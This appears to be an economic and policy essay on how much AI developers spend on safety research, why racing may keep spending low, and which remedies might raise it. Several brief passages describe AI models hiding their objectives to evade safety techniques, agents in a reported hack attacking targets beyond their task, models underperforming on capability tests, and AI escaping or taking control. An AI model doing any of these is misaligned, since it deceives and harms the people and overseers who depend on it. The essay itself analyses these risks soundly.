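Safety work also costs Anthropic more than the price of the chips, because its customers want more compute than it has. If serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the third quarter, as in the first half of the year, then at most about $2.7 billion of compute brought in $17 billion of revenue, or more than $6 for each dollar. That is an average, and the next dollar of compute would probably earn less. Anthropic could also take the compute from capability research rather than from customers. Still, a lack of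 cash probably isn't what limits safety spending, since Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand.

### What other developers publish

Anthropic's 6% seems to be the only figure of its kind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published what share of their compute or money goes to safety. Outsiders have estimated how OpenAI divides its compute between customers and research (Gan cites about three-quarters for research in 2024 and half in 2025), but those estimates don't separate out safety.

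Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half. The accounts are more precise than anything the American companies had released at the time. The breakdown covers only research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, with no line for safety, so a company can publish detailed costs without showing what it spends on prevention.

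Researchers have also measured safety's share of published papers, which is easy to count. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of all AI research papers concern safety. But most of those papers come from universities, and a developer's own publications are a poor guide to its work because companies keep capability research secret from competitors and have much less reason to hide safety research. If a developer published 10 of its 90 capability projects and 8 of its 10 safety projects, safety would make up 44% of its papers but only 10% of its projects.

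Headcounts avoid that bias but depend on job titles. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI had left, leaving around 16. His count would not have included an engineer who builds misuse filters for a product. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. A team of the same size might therefore do much more now, or might be checking work it can't fully follow.

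The Summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded seven developers. Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced systems. The reviewers graded policies, transparency and test results, so a company could improve its grade by publishing a document it already had. The index is useful for comparing what companies promise, but it doesn't measure how much they spend on safety. The institute's campaigning also gives it a reason to grade severely.

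### Pledges

OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety spending. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, gave the team 20 of them each year, and tripled its compute every year, which is about how fast You estimates its compute spending has been growing. The yearly total would go from 100 to 300, 900 and 2,700, and the team's share would fall from 20% to 7%, 2% and less than 1%. Over the four years, the team would receive 2% of OpenAI's compute.

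The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams, so some of the work continued, but nobody outside the company can tell how much compute that work received.

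Anthropic's main promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, was to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. This form of prevention would have cost far more than any research budget. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026).

Anthropic also publishes safety goals with dates, and has changed some of the dates. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" safety projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same people and resources for another safety goal. It also said that one idea under discussion, running its work on isolated networks, looked unrealistic within the next year or two. Moving resources between kinds of prevention isn't a cut, and most companies disclose less. But Anthropic had to choose between two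 safety goals it thinks important, so it is short of something, and with $131 billion in cash the shortage is more likely to be of people or chips than of money.

Some prevention never appears in a safety budget. In August 2026, OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training after a hack involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Pausing training for two weeks costs a developer more than a small safety team does in a year, but measures of safety's share of research compute would not record it.

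### How much would be enough

The best-known target comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, who called on companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research compute in the third quarter would have been $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion, against the estimated $0.4 billion. Counting staff as well, on the generous assumptions above, would bring safety to about a tenth of the research budget. The target also covers ethical use, which makes it somewhat easier to reach. The researchers offered the third as a judgement about priorities and did not derive it from costs and benefits, so falling short of it isn't proof of underfunding by any of the three benchmarks.

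Gan's model connects safety's share of compute to the risk of losing control of AI. It follows a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, while its models go from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months. The 5% is close to Anthropic's share, since the 6% of its research compute that goes to safety is about 4% of all its compute. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control during those 18 months, a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Raising safety's share to 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers that chance to 57.7%. Making the same sacrifice mostly at the beginning, with over a third of compute going to safety at first, lowers it to about 51%. If the chance starts at 25% instead, the second policy lowers it to 14%.

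These gains depend on Gan's assumptions about research. Gan assumes that half of what the developer learns about safety comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by a fifth, and nearly tripling it speeds up learning by 36%. Gan set the overall productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the outset would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another borrowed judgement. If safety research works much less well than that, the same compute brings a much smaller benefit.

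### What reducing the risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from what people pay to avoid dying. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. They infer this figure from small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. It means a typical person would give up about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

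At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $86,000. If the danger is spread over the next 20 years, it would be worth paying $5,000 a year, nearly 6% of output per person, to remove it. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

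The 6% is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. If spending removes only part of it, the most that is worth paying shrinks in proportion:

| Share of the 1% risk removed | Value per person | Most worth paying each year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 5.8% of output |
| Half | $50,000 | 2.9% |
| A fifth | $20,000 | 1.2% |
| A twentieth | $5,000 | 0.3% |

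These are upper limits, and as in the Gordon-Loeb model, the best amount is usually lower. Jones built a fuller model to find that amount, varying how large the risk is, how soon it arrives and how effectively spending reduces it. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even without counting the welfare of future generations. In the rest, the best amount was lower, and it was close to nothing where spending barely reduced the risk.

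The shortcut fails at Amodei's odds, where it would value avoiding a 10% chance of death at $1 million per person. That is more than 11 years of output per person, which nobody could pay. People's willingness to pay to avoid small risks can't be scaled up to large ones because, as in Martin and Pindyck's example, each sacrifice makes the next one more painful. A higher risk still justifies more spending, up to a point, but not in proportion to the risk.

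One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, nearly 200 times what Anthropic seems to spend on safety compute. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, since Jones is asking what a whole country should spend, and other developers, governments and charities also contribute. Probably no one could spend $300 billion well at short notice either, because it is more than seven times Anthropic's entire compute bill at the third quarter's rate and few people know how to do safety research.

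At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1.6 billion a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about one in two million. The same is true of the next $1.6 billion. Most people who think the risk is as high as 1%, let alone 10%, would expect competent research to lower it by that much. Their strongest reason for doubt would be that some safety work also makes models more capable and so brings the danger closer, in which case extra spending could do harm. Another reason is Anthropic's statement to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe.

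All of this concerns what is best for society as a whole. A company that counted only its own losses would value the same research far less, because its shareholders can lose no more than their shares.

### Are the warnings good for business?

If developers don't believe their own warnings, that would explain the gap between those warnings and their spending. Some critics suspect the warnings are partly commercial. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors more than the companies that help write them. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, outside observers connected Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown with its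 approaching share sale and "valuation management".

Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that a company that believes it is the responsible one can treat its own success as good for safety, and so feel justified in pursuing its business aggressively. This would explain how a developer could sincerely expect a 10% chance of disaster and still put most of its research compute into more powerful models.

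Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence for either side. Under US law, companies can be liable for hiding a risk from investors but rarely for listing too many, so lawyers tend to include everything. But a prospectus would be a good place to use existential risk as a sales pitch, and Anthropic gave it little space in about 94 pages of risks. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger is very serious, complains that the company played it down and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

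Amodei also gave his estimate of 10% to 25% three years before the share sale, and people with no AI products to sell, Bengio among them, have issued similar warnings. The staff who signed the July letter were asking for a slower pace, which could reduce the value of their own shares. Anthropic also told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, which would be an unlikely way to attract buyers. This evidence makes it unlikely that the worry is mainly advertising, though it doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere.

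## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety, and what could raise it

A developer whose leaders expect a 10% chance of disaster could still spend too little on preventing it. Safety work and capability research compete for the same compute, so a developer that moves chips into safety improves its models more slowly, and rivals that don't may overtake it. Few other industries face this problem as severely. A bank that pays for better security gives up some profit but doesn't risk losing the whole market to a less secure rival.

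### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each developer has a capability score for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

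A developer scores 1 if it wins and there is no disaster. Everyone scores 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer scores 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an *e* of 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. That gives the follower an average score of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win, so it overtakes.

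More generally, if the leader chooses safety *s* and has a lead of *d*, the follower scores about *s* − *d* by overtaking and (1 − *e*) × *s* by staying behind. It stays behind only if *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*. Here that is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster to stay in front. The highest safety level that a leader can keep is:

| Leader's advantage | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
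|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both developers in this model treat a disaster as a total loss, so racing can make them neglect safety even if none of the loss is external. A high *e* can come from motives other than greed. A company that thinks it would use powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals strongly dislikes losing to them, so it will cut more corners to win.

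Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow when developers know more about each other. Suppose each of two developers has a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. If neither knows who is ahead, both choose a safety level of 0.3. If both know, the leader's safety level averages only 0.2, because developers cut safety most when they can see that the race is close.

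The model has one race and one prize. In practice, developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company in second place can still make a lot of money, so the pressure to cut corners is probably weaker than in the model. The pressure would be closer to the model's if one developer could use AI to improve its own systems so quickly that nobody could catch up.

### What developers say about racing

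The employees who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), described much the same pressure, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI as well as Amodei, so the worry isn't confined to safety teams. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

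If racing is what holds safety back, we would expect developers to support a rule that slows everyone but refuse to slow down alone, and they have done both. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away but left the steps that would slow it down until others agree to them.

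Anthropic also expects its compute shares, including the 6% of research compute that goes to safety, to shift if the industry coordinates. The company has said that a pause by one developer would only change who the front-runner is, according to an article that Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, explains that the company's safety policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

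A company that didn't want to spend more on safety could say all of this too. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not enough to delay the share sale. A better test would be whether safety spending rises if an agreement takes effect. Anthropic has published a figure from before any agreement, so if its safety share stayed near 6% afterwards, racing would look more like an excuse for low spending than its cause.

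### How far the general explanations fit

Divided ownership explains OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's dissolved safety team had been promised compute but had to request it from managers, who reportedly kept refusing. Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and internal use. Whoever allocates it can see the whole trade-off, so the 6% is more likely a choice than an oversight. But Anthropic also warned investors that it could lose sight of some of its own operations as its models do more of the work, and any risks that went unnoticed as a result would have no department responsible for them.

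The explanation that developers underspend on safety because the losses fall on others fits the largest disasters well. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $500 billion, Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover about a quarter of it. Its shareholders would probably lose most of the value of their shares, but victims would bear the rest of the harm if insurers could not cover it either, which the prospectus warned might happen. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The explanation fits smaller incidents less well, because Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion incident in full and so has good reason to prevent one.

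The expectation of a government rescue is a poor explanation for why AI developers might spend too little on safety. No government could rescue people from an AI that had escaped human control, and Anthropic in particular can't count on government help. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. A government might still save a developer that thousands of businesses depend on, as Britain did when it guaranteed a loan for JLR, but there is little sign that developers are planning on it.

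Pressure from investors is harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race to win market share and attract investment, and points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. Shareholders can't easily vote for faster development, because Anthropic's founders keep control through a special share. But Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. It therefore has to keep increasing its revenue or raise more money, which lets investors influence it without winning a vote. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if its models didn't learn to improve themselves.

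Even so, safety costs little compared with those commitments. Doubling the estimated $1.6 billion a year that Anthropic spends on safety compute would add a yearly cost equal to 0.2% of the $800 billion. Investors would care much more about whether the chips came from capability research or serving customers, because moving those chips would affect how fast the company grows.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

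Gan's model is mainly about where extra compute for AI safety should come from. In the model, that compute lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%.

If a developer takes compute for safety research from its customers, they lose services immediately, but better models still arrive on time. Taking it from capability research delays those models. The delay lowers the risk by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives, but raises it by keeping the developer at each dangerous stage for longer. Under Gan's assumptions the extra learning matters more, so compute taken from capability research reduces the risk 25% more than compute taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

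Customers also lose from a slowdown, because better models reach them later. How much they lose depends on how many of the research chips the developer can use to serve them once the dangerous period ends. If it could use all of them, the customers' share of compute would jump from 45% to 95%. Customers would then lose more from delay, and it would be better to take the safety compute from them now. If it could use none, their share would stay at 45% and it would be better to take the compute from research. The break-even share is 63.5%.

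Gan adds that, whatever happens to the chips, a developer like Anthropic should probably take compute from research before taking it from customers. Little of its compute spending serves paying customers, so there is less to take from them, and a cut causes less delay when the research programme is very large.

In the model, halving capability research's share of compute delays the end of the 18-month period by only about four months, because research speed rises with the square root of compute and the developer keeps adding chips. A developer with a six-month lead could make that cut and still finish first if its rivals didn't speed up.

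These results rest on assumed risk judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered its numbers "for the sake of example". Moving compute into safety early roughly halves the total hazard over the whole period, whether Gan starts from a 75% or a 25% chance. On the same assumptions, someone who thinks the risk is 1% should expect that policy to lower it to about 0.5%.

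In Gan's model, a regulator also chooses the shares and enforces them, and the developer has no aims of its own. Competition appears only as a rule that no AI model may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan's model therefore shows what regulation might achieve, but it doesn't predict what a competing developer would do. A real developer would lose something by drawing on either source, because customers bring in revenue and research keeps its place in the race.

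### Would more safety spending help?

One reason to doubt that developers underspend is that customers want some kinds of safety, so developers already have a commercial reason to pay for those. Good safety practices also help with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, the rivals almost always become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top". This competition works best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and much less well for research that would matter only if a future model tried to escape control.

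Safety work also makes models more capable, and the AI Futures Project has roughly estimated by how much. It assumes that putting 25% of a developer's compute into safety would advance capability as much as putting another 5% into capability research, a ratio of one-fifth. At that ratio, moving 10% of all compute from capability to safety would slow capability as much as cutting capability research by 8% of all compute. Most of the benefit of slowing capability would remain, but the ratio is an assumption.

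More money may not buy more safety, because the shortage may be of people and ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety research works the same way, doubling its compute alone would speed it up by about 37%, while doubling both compute and staff would double its speed.

AI is changing this calculation because models now do some of the researchers' work, so compute can partly replace people. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the company's extra research compute. If either estimate is right, a developer could probably buy more safety research than you would expect from the size of its staff. But Anthropic warned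 investors that misaligned models could undermine the research they carry out, so people still have to check it. Because good checkers take years to train, a shortage of them is a reason to start spending early.

A developer might also reasonably spend less on safety because it can use research that others have paid for and published. If every developer does that, nobody pays for the research. A similar problem affects free software that thousands of firms use but few help maintain. Published research also helps only if the leading developers adopt it. In the race model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a rival's careful work does not help if the winner skipped the precautions.

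### Minimum shares of compute

A rule requiring every developer to use a minimum share of its compute for safety would reduce the pressure to race, since no company would fall behind by obeying it. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could, for example, require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research.

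A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and developers would have an incentive to blur the difference. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on safety compute, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, if publication revealed too much about how their best models worked, developers wouldn't test safety ideas on them. The group would therefore start the minimum for safety compute at about 5%, low enough that little harm would come if companies wasted all of it, and raise it once the rule seemed to work.

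A developer could get round the rule by paying an outside company to generate training data on compute that counts as customer service, then buying the data back. It could also train its models on customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both, and have auditors with employee-level access check that developers comply.

Such rules need reliable figures, which Dean and Larsen want companies to publish regularly. A developer would record every job run on its chips, classify each as capability research or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random but weighted towards larger ones, so that outsiders could judge the classification. An independent auditor would then check it.

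Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies could run research on compute they don't report or label capability work as something else. If even a stricter audit could be off by six percentage points, a developer under a 15% cap on capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

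Anthropic's experience with outside evaluators shows how competition can limit what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR a lot of access but kept the right to remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Karpf objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

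### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses losses that fall on others, but it is much weaker against disasters that would cost more than a developer has (the judgment-proof problem). Victims must also show which company's model caused the damage and, in many cases, that the company rather than a criminal user was responsible.

Courts could partly solve the judgment-proof problem by charging more for near misses, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024. Suppose a developer's agents break into other companies' systems and do $5 million of damage. A court finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have done $500 billion of damage, of which the developer could have paid only $131 billion. The court adds a thousandth of the $369 billion shortfall, or $369 million, to the bill. Over many such incidents, the developer would pay for all the harm it could be expected to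 cause, including harm it could never have paid for at once.

This rule would cover incidents like the hack involving Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei describes the hack's economic damage as minimal, but thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. The extra charge would depend on how likely a court thought that was. It would be $369 million if the court put the probability at 1 in 1,000, but only $369,000 at 1 in a million. Developers would also have a strong reason to keep near misses secret unless the law punished concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

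Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check developers' precautions, but only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover and a $500 billion disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The insurer would expect to pay out $10 million a year, while the expected loss to everyone would be $500 million, so its premiums and inspections would reflect about 2% of the harm. If the government covered the rest without charging careless companies more, developers would have even less reason to take care. A large developer could also set up its own insurance company, which would satisfy the law without giving any outsider a reason to inspect the developer.

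Both remedies reduce the temptation to race among companies that face the same courts, but neither stops a race with developers in countries that don't enforce the same rules.

### Public money

Governments could pay for safety research that no developer would gain from funding alone. This addresses the free-rider problem between companies and could train more researchers. Gan points out that Jones ends a paper on how much to spend on AI risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for such research. The tax would also make capability research more expensive, which could slow the race a little, but developers could avoid it by building data centres abroad.

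A developer can accept a government grant for safety research without doing any more of it. If the government gave a company $500 million for safety research it already planned to do, the company could move $500 million of its own money to capability research. Giving the money to universities and non-profits avoids this, but they need access to the most advanced models, which the developers control. The AI Futures Project has proposed letting companies meet part of a required safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety groups. Public funding also doesn't oblige developers to use the findings.

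### Slowing the whole industry

An agreement to slow down together is the most direct answer to racing. In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2, *e* was 0.5 and the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.4. Now suppose both developers agree to full safety:

| | No agreement | Both keep the agreement | Follower cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Follower's score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
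| Chance of disaster | 60% | 0% | 20% |

Both developers do better under the agreement, even though the same one wins. But the follower does best if it cheats, so a promise isn't enough. To win by cheating, it has to lower its safety level by more than 0.2, so an audit that could detect a violation of that size would protect the agreement even if it missed smaller ones. If the two developers were almost level, a tiny violation would decide the race, and no realistic audit would catch it. An agreement is therefore easiest to enforce when one developer has a clear lead.

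The leader also gains more than the follower, which supports some of the suspicion about Amodei's proposal. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The proposal could still be right, since the follower gains as well, but the leader's larger gain is a reason not to let it write the rules.

Companies may be unable to make such an agreement on their own. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and Anthropic argues that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, limit how far AI may improve itself without human control, and pace development. The think tank IFP would apply limits only if automated AI research crossed a threshold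 of severe risk. Developers would then have an incentive to move compute from that research to customers or safety research. This approach would be less of a burden if the danger never appeared, but it depends on someone correctly measuring whether the threshold has been crossed. The AI Futures Project warns that developers might train their models to underperform on the tests used to measure this.

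A national rule would not bind foreign developers. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies copy the outputs of American models and would have fewer new methods to steal. Its example assumes a rival would need about a year to catch up, which limits how long a country can safely slow down alone.

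Some ways of slowing AI development would also be easy to undermine. If a government stopped companies from training new models for six months, they could generate data beforehand and train faster once the pause ended. Another AI Futures Project proposal would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. This would slow development most when AI was improving fastest, but auditors would have to decide whether each use of a newer model counted as research.

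Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to put a more durable international agreement in place.
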